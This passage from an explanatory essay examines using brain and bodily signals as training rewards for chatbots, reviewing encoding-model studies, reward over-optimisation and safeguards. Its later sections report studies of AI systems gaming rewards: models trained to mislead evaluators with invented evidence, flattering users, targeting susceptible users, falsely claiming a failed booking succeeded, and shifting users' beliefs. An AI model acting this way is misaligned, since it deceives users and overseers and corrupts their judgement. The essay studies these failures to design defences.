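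In the last three of ten rounds, the pictures selected by ratings scored about 1.7 points higher on a ten-point fear scale than the control pictures. The pictures selected by skin response differed from the control pictures by only 0.05 points.

Valevicius and colleagues don't report whether the skin responses grew. If they did, the algorithm had found pictures that aroused the body without frightening anyone. Otherwise, the signal was probably too noisy for a search through only 80 pictures. The pictures selected by skin response mostly drifted towards insects, as those selected by ratings did, while the control pictures drifted towards mammals, which suggests that the signal did guide the search to some extent. But the skin-response pictures lacked whatever makes an insect frightening, and asking people for ratings was a better way to find frightening pictures.

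### Sentences that drive the language network

Text can vary in far more ways than a checkerboard, too many to test them all in a scanner. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) therefore searched with software first. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences while fMRI recorded activity in their language network, a set of areas on the left side of the brain that respond much more to language than to other things. The researchers ran the same sentences through GPT2-XL, an older language model, and took the numbers from one of its middle layers. They then fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to predict the average brain response.

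The resulting encoding model scored about 1.8 million sentences from existing text collections. Tuckute and colleagues showed the 250 sentences with the highest predicted responses and the 250 with the lowest to new people in the scanner. In three readers who saw all the sentences in mixed order, the high-scoring ones produced a response 85.7% above that to ordinary sentences, and the low-scoring ones a response 97.5% below it. In four other readers, who saw the sentences in blocks of one kind, the differences shrank to 12.9% above and 56.6% below.

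The directions agree, but the sizes are very uncertain with so few people. Blocks may also give readers time to get used to odd sentences, which would explain why the increase shrank the most. If so, a chatbot that used this trick constantly would gain less from it than one that used it occasionally.

For ordinary sentences, the encoding model's predictions correlated at only 0.30 with the new readers' responses, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation between sentences. That was enough because the researchers kept only one sentence in 7,200 at each end of the range of predicted responses.

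"Turin loves me not, nor will" was among the sentences predicted to drive the language network, and "We were sitting on the couch" was among those predicted to suppress it. The response was strongly related to how surprising and how well formed a sentence was. If a company rewarded a chatbot for activity in the language network, taking it as a sign of engaged reading, training would push the chatbot towards slightly broken sentences and away from clear ones. These effects occurred in people who had played no part in building the model, so measuring each reader's real response would not prevent the problem.

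### Steering pictures with EEG

*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with EEG, a more likely sensor for everyday feedback than a scanner. It starts from the EEG response to a target picture and looks for other pictures that evoke a similar response. In each round it scores a few pictures by how close their responses are to the target response, then uses the best ones to choose or generate the next few. It needs only these scores, not a theory of why a picture scored well.

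Much of the testing used simulated EEG. Networks trained on earlier recordings from ten people predicted the EEG for each picture, and their predictions correlated at about 0.33 with the real recordings. The average similarity to the target rose from 0.60 for random pictures to 0.85 in the best round, though part of that rise comes from choosing the best round. The scores also weren't comparable between people. For one simulated participant, random pictures scored 0.88, higher than the best optimised pictures for eight of the other nine.

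Ten people then tried a live version. Each memorised a target picture for a minute, then looked at a series of new ones while their EEG guided the search. Their ratings of how closely the pictures resembled the target rose over ten rounds. This is the paper's most convincing result, because the ratings did not steer the search, so they provide a separate check on it. However, people who know that a system is homing in on a picture may rate its later attempts more generously. Presenting a series of random pictures in the same way would show how much of the rise this explains.

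Li and colleagues also found that the EEG scores correlated with the ratings, but they excluded four of the ten people from that analysis. They said the recordings were poor but gave no numerical threshold for what counted as poor. With so few people, the choice of whom to exclude could easily decide the result. In another task, people's ratings of how positive the pictures made them feel rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. That task used the ratings themselves as feedback, so the increase is not evidence that EEG can steer someone's mood.

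Quite different images can evoke similar EEG, as Li and colleagues point out, and this is the most important limitation for training an AI. In one of their analyses, the similarity between two pictures and the similarity between their EEG features correlated at only 0.23. Some overlap is unavoidable, because each recording in the simulations consists of 17 channels with 250 readings each, or 4,250 numbers, many of them mostly noise, while even a small colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains nearly 200,000. If a good picture and a bad one evoke about the same response, they will earn about the same reward, and the policy will drift towards whichever is easier to produce.

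### Software in place of the viewer

A search can go much further when an encoding model replaces the person, as in Zhuang and colleagues' simulated car and the large-scale version of Donoso's proposal. The policy can then earn reward just by exploiting the model's mistakes.

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, one of the best encoding models, developed at Meta. It predicts fMRI activity at about 20,000 points on the brain's surface once a second. Existing AI models first turn video, sound and text into numbers, and a second network learns to combine these into a prediction. The data comprises more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. The researchers trained the model on only 25 of them and used the other 695 to test its predictions for new people.

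For most of those people, TRIBE v2 predicted the group's average response better than the person's own recording did. In the cleanest dataset, its correlation with the average was close to 0.4, about twice that of the median person. This is a real achievement, but a single recording is so noisy that beating it isn't very hard, and a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variation. The group average is also the wrong target for finding out what one particular reader objected to. Tuning the model on up to an hour of a new person's recordings significantly improved its predictions for that person.

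Two of TRIBE v2's weaknesses would matter especially for chatbots. Among the versions that used only one kind of input, the text version did worst. The model's scores were also two to three times lower for structures beneath the cortex, and one of the regions Donoso hopes to use as a reward, the ventral striatum, lies there. Accuracy will probably improve, since it rose with more data and showed no sign of levelling off. *RABBiT* (2026), a newer model for speech, outperformed TRIBE v2 in some areas in a comparison using sound alone.

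An encoding model used as a reward would also have to work on material unlike its own training data, because the AI being trained keeps producing new outputs. Nasirzadeh Orang and While (2026), in *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?*, tested TRIBE v2 on data charts, which look nothing like films. An earlier study had scanned people as they read bubble charts and three-dimensional surface charts, and found 14 differences in cortical activity between the two. TRIBE v2 predicted the direction of 11 of them correctly. Guessing would do that well about 3% of the time, so something the model had learned carried over to charts, though the test covered only the direction of the differences and not their size.

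The three wrong predictions are more informative. Each was consistent across the 60 pairs of charts, with a margin of error that excluded zero. Unless the original study was mistaken, these errors are systematic, and a policy rewarded for activity in one of those areas would learn to make the wrong chart.

Models of this kind also exist for EEG. *Concept2Brain* (Santos-Mayo, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) used recordings from 88 people who looked at 360 photographs. Given a new picture or a written description, the model simulates a response for each of 88 virtual participants. For most pictures it had not learned from, the simulated and real EEG correlated at more than 0.6.

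A model that produced the same average wave every time might also score fairly well on that measure, because all pictures evoke broadly similar waves. A reward has to rank outputs correctly, and the evidence that the model could do this is weaker. Santos-Mayo and colleagues generated responses to 1,078 pictures with known ratings of emotional arousal. One late wave usually grows with emotional content, and its size in the generated responses correlated at 0.23 with the ratings, so the two shared about 5% of their variation. The brain wave, rather than the model, may explain some of this weakness, because the link is only moderate in real recordings too. The researchers advise particular caution with text, since the model learned only from pictures.

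For one of the 360 photographs, an erotic one, the correlation between the simulated and real responses was −0.2, so the simulated response was slightly closer to the opposite of the real one. Santos-Mayo and colleagues suspect that CLIP, the OpenAI model that analyses the pictures, represented this one badly because of content-safety restrictions. One bad prediction in 360 hardly affects the average, but a system could still learn to exploit it during training.

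### Pictures that excite a simulated brain

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, show how easy it is to push an encoding model's predictions to extremes. With the model fixed, they calculated at each step which small changes to a picture would raise the predicted activity in a chosen brain area, and made them. To avoid pictures that raise predicted activity everywhere, they subtracted the predicted activity in the rest of the cortex. Each picture took 3,000 steps on a single consumer graphics card.

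The pictures the search produced for a brain area that responds to faces contained eyes, noses and jawlines, so TRIBE v2 had learned something true about that area. But the picture with the highest predicted activity was not the clearest face. It scored 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a real face and 0.04 for a line drawing. The fourfold difference from the photograph is only a rough guide, because Bladon and Bent tried just one photograph. When the search could use colour, it covered the face in a fine pink and teal texture that raised the prediction without making the picture look more like a face.

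Restricting the search to natural-looking pictures makes the results less strange, but the predicted responses can still exceed the normal range. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator trained on ordinary pictures, and the predicted responses in the target areas were consistently higher than those to natural images. For the primary visual cortex, the search produced high-contrast textures and edges. The algorithm in Essen, which worked with real people in the scanner, had also arrived at high contrast.

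Bladon and Bent did not show their pictures to anyone, so it is unknown whether a real face area would respond four times as strongly or hardly at all. Tuckute and colleagues ran this kind of check in a small exploratory test with two people. They had software rewrite random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response, instead of searching existing text. The sentences meant to drive the language network raised its activity by 57%. The ones meant to suppress it failed, probably because they often looked like lists of words, which the encoding model had not been trained on. Both sets came from the same method and model, and the failure was only visible in the new scans.

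### How quality can fall while the predicted reward rises

A mistake that is too rare to show up in testing can take over once training searches hard enough. Suppose that predicted reward and true quality have a correlation of 0.5 across ordinary outputs. One output in 1,000, however, contains something that the encoding model badly misjudges. It gets a predicted reward five standard deviations above average, although its quality is two standard deviations below. These numbers are invented. The simplest way to optimise is to generate several outputs and keep the one with the highest predicted reward:

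| Outputs to choose from | Predicted reward of the choice | True quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | −2.0 |

Optimising harder by choosing from more outputs helps up to about 100 outputs. Beyond that, the chosen output is increasingly likely to be one the predictor misjudged, and quality collapses while the predicted reward keeps rising. Ordinary testing would probably miss this problem. Concept2Brain's test sets contained 36 pictures each, and a set of that size would have a 96% chance of containing no misjudged output.

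Researchers call this over-optimisation and have studied it mostly with reward models trained on ratings or on the choices of another model. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured it in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As a policy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell.

The newest results follow the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between training steps 320 and 460, while its rating by a separate gold judge fell from 803 to 502. If these ratings use the usual Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, the reward model would prefer the later version in about 72% of comparisons and the gold judge would prefer the earlier one in about 85%.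 A second policy, trained against an off-the-shelf reward model, had reached a gold rating of only 542 by step 460, but this was higher than the first policy's. The better reward model therefore gave a higher peak but a worse result when training ran too long. The paper cautions that the fall in gold rating is not a measured decline in quality as judged by people.

Bodily rewards may be especially easy to over-optimise, because a decoder usually outputs only a number. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compared reward models trained on an expert's written feedback with ones trained only on the expert's scores. The policy over-optimised the score-only models within 200 training steps. Updating the reward model corrected this, but the policy then over-optimised the new version just as quickly. The models trained on written feedback were significantly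 more robust. A skin response comes with no explanation, so a reward model trained on it would be more like the score-only models.

More recordings would help, though slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a simplified mathematical model to derive a limit on how much a policy can really improve:

Δ ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

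Δ is the average gain in true reward over the starting policy, and σ is how much true reward varies between outputs. M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from, and p is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given request. K measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting point, and is the average of the logarithm that β penalises in Donoso's formula.

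The limit depends on the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM). Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further training can't raise the limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Extra data raises the limit very little because of the logarithm and the square root. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by about 37%.

In Aouad and colleagues' experiments over that range, the best true reward a policy reached followed this pattern closely, and only a little more loosely when about a third of the labels were wrong. This tolerance may not extend to noisy decoders, because the wrong labels in this experiment were random and fell mostly on close calls. A decoder that confuses surprise with disapproval makes systematic errors, and some of them would be on clear cases. The labels also came from a 70-billion-parameter AI model, not from people or bodily signals.

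Optimising an imperfect reward doesn't always lower true quality. Without the misjudged outputs in the invented example, true quality would keep rising, to 1.6 for the best of 1,000 and 1.9 for the best of 10,000. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler case, a reward that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every output correctly, so optimising it does no harm. By contrast, the same paper describes an edited prompt that raised one measure of an AI's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, while the AI got no better at finding defects.

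### No known case with a chatbot

No published study seems to show a language model gaming a live physiological reward. This is only slightly reassuring, because hardly anyone has trained a language model on such a reward. The film-review model learned from old recordings, and the EEG interface for pictures used the signal only to decide when to stop. The nearest case is the alpha-wave music, where the predicted reward rose sharply but the listeners' EEG barely changed. However, that generator trained against a reward model, not live listeners.

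A chatbot would probably be slow to learn to game a live signal. The Essen algorithm had two settings to adjust and a strong effect to find, while a chatbot can vary its answers in countless ways, and each reader's response is noisy. Learning could be much quicker if a simple shortcut exists. Capital letters, exclamation marks and bold type are written equivalents of contrast, and line breaks may affect when a reader blinks. Language models already produce all of these occasionally, so training would only have to make them more common.

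## Real reactions to bad outputs

Better equipment could prevent many of these shortcuts. But even a perfect decoder, unaffected by bold type or badly timed blinks, would measure only what a person believes and feels. People believe false things and enjoy answers that are bad for them, so a policy can get a high reward for a bad output that someone sincerely believes or enjoys.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. R\* is what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. R_human is the verdict of a person with limited time. R_train is the score that training maximises, usually from a reward model. A better decoder could bring R_train closer to what people actually think, but it would not narrow the gap between R_human and R\*, because that gap comes from what people don't know or don't notice.

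### Errors that the rater misses

Psychologists compare noticed and unnoticed errors by giving people a fast task, such as pressing a key for some pictures but not for others, and asking them to signal whenever they realise they have made a mistake. The Pe, the positive part of the brain's error response, is a better guide to awareness than the negative part. According to *Error-related negativity and error awareness in a Go/No-go task*, studies have consistently found a larger Pe for errors people noticed.

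The early negative wave, the error-related negativity (ERN), is more contested. *Error awareness and the insula* recounts that researchers long believed it followed every error, noticed or not, until experiments linked a smaller ERN to a lower chance of noticing. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues found that people can also notice an error without an ERN.

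If an ERN does follow some unnoticed errors, a decoder tuned to it could catch mistakes that the rater misses, but this probably wouldn't help much with chatbots. In the key-pressing experiments, people know the right response but their finger slips. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* describes two main explanations of the ERN, a conflict that arises after the response and a prediction error. Both seem to require the brain to already have some idea of the right response. A reader who has never heard of a court case has nothing to compare a false citation with, so neither wave should appear.

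The evidence for brain responses to unnoticed errors also has a weakness, because all such studies rely on people to signal their own errors, as Klein, Ullsperger and Danielmeier (2013) point out in *Assessing error awareness without relying on introspective judgment?*. If someone notices an error but doesn't bother to signal it, the error is counted as unnoticed and may add a brain response that truly unnoticed errors don't produce.

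Training a model can make people miss its errors more often. Wen and colleagues applied RLHF to two open models of about seven billion parameters, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge whether outputs were correct, with a bonus for being right. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten minutes per program.

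| Task, and source of the training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after RLHF | All verdicts that were mistaken, before → after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; people's judgements of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions; general chatbot preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs; two simple software tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, an error signal that perfectly decoded the evaluators' beliefs would have flagged 59% of wrong answers before training but only 35% afterward. After training, the evaluators did worse than a coin flip, and the signal would have reproduced their mistakes.

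Other bodily measures would probably not have shown that anything was wrong. The students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so a headset measuring attention would have shown that they were working hard. The readers also approved more wrong answers with complete confidence. Donoso's idea of giving more weight to ratings that come with signs of confidence would therefore have increased the influence of some of the worst labels, assuming that the readers' bodily signals matched the confidence they reported.

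The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. In one example, a faulty program from the trained model passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's faulty program was easier to catch, even though it passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

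These models are small and old by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. But *Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern. RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction score to more than 80%. On one benchmark, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

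### Answers that please

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial had, in combination, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

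The tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called that decision wrong.

Bodily signals from ordinary users would probably have rewarded the flattery. Brain-imaging studies have often found that praise raises activity in the ventral striatum, one of the two regions Donoso suggests as a source of reward. Pupil size would have been no better a warning. *Beyond Self-Report*, a review of consumer research methods, covers recent research indicating that pupils widen at emotionally arousing material, whether pleasant or unpleasant. A system that treated wide pupils as a sign of engagement would have counted both the flattery and the responses that fuelled anger as successes.

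Timing is another problem. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A skin response comes even sooner than a click. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's enthusiastic advice may regret it a month later, when no sensor is recording their reaction.

Sensors might have picked up the expert testers' unease, but the testers had already told OpenAI about it. Sensors would have added information only if many ordinary users felt the same unease and didn't mention it, and nobody knows whether they did. They would at least have covered everyone who wore one, including people who don't click to give feedback.

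Donoso's formula shows how pleasure could outweigh a rater's better judgement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures sycophancy as how often a model agrees with a false belief implied by the prompt. Suppose a reference model agrees 20% of the time, and readers' neural term B is 0.5 higher when it does. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, as before, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^1.5, or about 4.5, which raises the agreement rate to 53%. If raters recognise the flattery and mark it down by 0.1, the rate still rises to 29%. They would have to mark it down by 0.15 to cancel the effect of their enjoyment.

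### A chatbot that singles out susceptible users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the chatbot Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users described a temptation, such as going back to drugs, and some of them approved when the chatbot encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users approved, the chatbot learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

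The other 98% of users offer little protection because the policy π(y|x) can respond differently to each input x, which includes what users have written about themselves. How dependent users react determines which reply to them scores best. Their rarity mainly slows learning, but it also makes the problem harder to find. If the chatbot behaved badly with 90% of the susceptible users, a random audit would find fewer than two bad conversations per hundred. In the 2% case, standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

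In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A real customer would be satisfied until they reached the airport, and every sensor would record that satisfaction. Williams and colleagues then used a second AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk people out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather in New York.

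These users were simulated, so the experiment can't show how real users' bodies would react. If a chatbot encourages someone to take drugs, that person may feel relief and guilt at once. A perfect decoder could detect both, but the developer would still have to decide which one to use as training feedback.

Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Sensors on users could remove that protection. In the 2026 design that uses a listener's EEG as a continuous reward, the language model would be rewarded for pleasing that person and would get increasingly detailed evidence of what pleases them.

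### When the system changes the person

So far the person's standards have stayed the same, but a system can also earn more reward by changing them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set out the mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning has one reward function. Theirs has a different one for each cognitive state c, which includes anything that affects how the person judges events, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. If each event counts as the person feels about it at the time, the total is

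U = Σ R_{c_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

where s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is what the system does, s_{t+1} is the situation that follows and c_t is the person's state at that moment. The system's actions affect c_t as well as s_t.

In the paper's example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each later one at +100. Doing nothing from the start scores 0. The table shows the total score if the AI shows him one at every step.

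| Number of steps | Judged by Bob at each moment | Judged by Bob as he was at the start | Judged by Bob as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| 10 | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

A live bodily signal records each reaction as it happens, so it would produce the scores judged at each moment. From the third step on, those scores are higher for converting Bob than for leaving him alone, although the original Bob would have objected. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to the last column, where a rater judges an output after it has had its effect, so ordinary ratings are vulnerable to the same problem.

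An encoding model trained on Bob's early recordings and never updated would keep predicting roughly the reactions he had at the start, which protects him here. But if he had believed in conspiracy theories when the recordings were made, the model would keep rewarding them after he had changed his mind.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible states and a one-way change between them. If the system can earn a higher average reward by changing the person than by not doing so, then over a long enough period the best policy changes the person. Shorter planning periods remove some of these incentives but create others. Clickbait, for instance, brings an immediate reward and loses the reader's trust only later, so the incentive to use it is strongest for a system that plans one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues also compare eight ways of defining the goal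 and find that each one either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be practical.

The example looks more alarming than it should because Bob changes his mind at the first attempt. If each conspiracy theory had a 1% chance of converting him, the AI would need about 160 steps for influencing him to be worthwhile on average. A chatbot that learns from one reply at a time would be unlikely to find such a strategy. Williams and colleagues trained over only one or two turns in their main experiments, and training became unstable when they tried up to ten.

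### How much can a chatbot change someone?

The best evidence on slow, hidden influence is fairly reassuring. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

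Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, the standard error of the difference between two groups would be about 0.04 standard deviations before adjusting for people's earlier opinions. The covert effect may therefore be close to zero.

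This is evidence against the idea that a chatbot can easily remake its users' politics without their noticing, but it is weaker evidence about training on reactions. The researchers set the chatbot's goal and had it argue against users' existing views, whereas a system that learned from users' pleasure would more likely reinforce those views. An economic policy may also come up in only a few conversations over eight weeks, while someone's loneliness or anger at a relative could come up every day.

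Influence can also be overt. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), AI systems changed people's minds more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, apparently because they supplied more information faster. Velez and colleagues answer that chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracy. Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) likewise argues that the strong effects found in studies have not appeared outside them. However, a person who chooses to discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot every evening enters an openly persuasive conversation voluntarily.

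People may react positively to that kind of conversation from the start. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Both versions changed people's beliefs substantially. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who heard the case against it.

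So the initial penalty of −100 might not exist for someone who, unlike Bob, is undecided. A system that learned from these people's approval, whether given on a screen or measured in their bodies, could get more reward for promoting the theory than for debunking it. Later corrections reversed the effect, and instructing the AI to provide only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

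### Doubts that raters keep to themselves

A bodily signal would be most useful when a rater has doubts that the rating doesn't reflect. A rater in a hurry may approve an answer despite doubting it, and a polite one may not want to object. If the doubt shows in the body, a sensor could detect an approval that the rater didn't quite mean.

An experiment that swapped raters' choices suggests that they do let problems pass without objecting. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 online raters to pick the better of two AI answers, 20 times each. In four of the 20 cases, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked them to justify it. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps. One rater chose a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

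*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence from pupil dilation that some people notice such swaps without reporting them. This is the closest thing to a test of the hopeful case, and the result is encouraging. An early reading may be especially valuable, because a person's original opinion might be gone by the time a company asked for a considered one. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments in which people came to like the swapped option more within seconds.

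But people in these experiments have just made the choice themselves, so they can compare the swap with it, much as people who press the wrong key know which one they meant to press. The result doesn't show that pupil measurements can detect a false citation that the reader has no reason to doubt. Hidden awareness can also be found without a sensor. Careful reading of comments from Wu's raters showed that some who raised no objection had written justifications matching their original choice. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, evaluators mostly approved the additional faulty programs with 75% confidence instead of 100%, so asking about confidence had already brought out some doubt.

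Hidden doubt could still be worth measuring. In an invented example, 30 of 100 approved answers are wrong, and raters privately doubt 40% of the wrong ones and 15% of the right ones. A perfect doubt detector would flag 12 wrong answers and about 10 right ones. Roughly half of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with fewer than a quarter of the rest, so the flags would be a good guide to which answers to recheck, though they would miss 18 of the 30 wrong ones. Nobody seems to have measured the real figures by repeating the experiment on misleading answers with sensors on the raters.

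The benefit could shrink if the same signal became part of the reward. A policy that loses points whenever a reader feels doubt can learn to avoid the penalty by being right or by sounding more certain. In the question-answering experiment, one trained model supported a wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed, citing the statistics.

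## Designs that limit gaming

A signal of doubt is most useful when suppressing it does not increase the policy's reward, which depends on how the developer uses the signal in training. Most safeguards reduce one kind of gaming but leave another unchanged or make it worse.

### Recording first and training later

Recording signals offline removes the live feedback loop through which a person can learn to steer the system and the system can learn what works on that person. Raters who never see the effect of their signals get no practice in changing them, and a policy that never interacts with an individual rater can't tailor its outputs to that rater.

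The drawback of recording reactions offline is that the policy trains against a model of past reactions and can exploit that model's mistakes throughout training. The alpha-wave music may have had this problem. Offline recording therefore protects better against raters who try to game the signal than against a policy that searches hard for the model's mistakes.

Working in batches is a compromise in which the developer records reactions to the current outputs, trains a little, then records reactions to the new outputs, ideally from different people. The evidence for this is modest. In the experiment with an expert's scores, updating the reward model helped only temporarily, so the amount of training per batch probably matters as much as the number of batches.

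### Adding the signal to ratings

Donoso treats brain data as a scarce complement to ordinary training data and would save it for the most valuable steps. Keeping ratings in the reward also makes gaming harder, because a dishonest rater has to fake both the rating and the bodily response. But in a weighted sum like the RLHB objective, a large enough neural term B can outweigh any rating.

Capping B helps only if B's weight α is also small. If B is limited to the range from −1 to 1, it can change the relative odds of two outputs by at most a factor of e^(2α/β). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, that is about 400. Keeping the factor to 2 with the same β requires an α of no more than about 0.035. At that weight, a difference of 0.07 between two outputs' rating scores is enough to cancel the signal, so the signal has little effect unless the scores are nearly equal.

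A stricter rule gives each output the lower of its two scores, so a bad output has to pass both tests to score well. Suppose raters miss 40% of bad outputs and the decoder misses 30%. If the misses are unrelated, only 12% of bad outputs pass both. If the decoder misses only outputs that the rater also misses, 30% pass, the same as with the decoder alone. The rule also rejects good outputs that fail either test.

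There is little evidence that combining physiological signals with other feedback improves training. Adding EEG did not improve the reward models in *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, and in one robot-arm study the success rate fell when the brain signal had a high weight. Neither experiment tested whether the combination was harder to game.

### Weighting ratings and flagging disagreement

Using the signal to weight ratings by confidence is meant to reduce the influence of careless raters, but it can also change which answer wins without correcting any bad ratings. Suppose 60% of raters correctly prefer answer A but hesitate, so their ratings get a weight of 0.5, while 40% confidently prefer answer B and get a weight of 0.8. B then wins by 0.32 to 0.30. The overconfidence of readers in Wen and colleagues' study suggests that misleading answers could easily have this effect. Before using such weights, a developer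 should test raters on questions with known answers to check that the confident ones are right more often.

A safer use is to send an answer to an expert when the rater's click doesn't match their physiological signals. In the earlier invented example, a doubt detector flagged about 22 of 100 approved answers, and 12 of those were wrong. An expert who picked approved answers at random would have to read 40 to find 12 wrong ones. A detector error wastes some of the expert's time, and a rater who fakes doubt gets only a second opinion on the answer.

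The policy can still benefit indirectly, because if experts correct only the flagged answers, training penalises only the errors that cause doubt. To prevent this, experts could also review a random tenth of the unflagged answers and count each of those reviews ten times. The corrected ratings would then be right on average, whichever errors the detector missed. This adds about eight reviews per 100 answers, though the large weights make the result noisier.

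### Keeping a signal out of training

A developer could also test the policy with a second signal, or with recordings from a separate panel of people, and never train on the result. Training favours outputs that the reward overrates, so errors accumulate in whatever signal is used for training. The held-out signal has errors too, but it stays informative because training hasn't selected for them. If the developer adds it to the reward, training will start to select for its errors, and it will no longer be a good test.

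Keeping one signal out of training to use as a test may sacrifice fairly little improvement in quality. Suppose each of two signals equals true quality plus its own random error, and the errors vary as much as the quality does. One signal then has a correlation of 0.71 with quality, and the average of both has a correlation of 0.82. If outputs are selected by score, and quality and errors follow bell curves, the improvement in quality is proportional to this correlation. Training on one signal instead of both therefore gives up about 13% of the improvement, but leaves the other signal available to warn when something goes wrong.

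A gap between the two signals can appear even without gaming. In this example, selection that raises the trained signal by 2 points raises true quality and the held-out signal by 1, because half of the apparent gain is chance error in the trained signal. The held-out gain should stay at about half the trained gain however much training is done. If that fraction falls as training continues, the policy is probably gaming the trained signal.

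The check also has to fail in different ways from the reward. Skin conductance is a poor check on pupil size, because excitement raises both. Testing on new people with the same sensors would catch a policy that exploits one person's quirks, but not one that uses a trick that works on everybody, as Tuckute and colleagues' odd sentences seemed to. Expert judgement, software tests or the person's own opinion a week later would be better checks, although they are slower.

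Even a good check becomes less reliable with use. Picking the best of 20 versions by the held-out signal applies only mild pressure, but a team that consults the signal every day and keeps whatever raises it is training on it by hand. A check is also useless if the company overrides it, as OpenAI did when expert testers had doubts about GPT-4o. Deciding in advance what result would stop a release takes little effort and would help prevent this.

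### Planting known answers

Recalibration deals with signals that drift, fade or change as raters learn. The developer mixes in items with known answers and checks whether the decoder still responds to them correctly. These checks also catch raters who have stopped paying attention.

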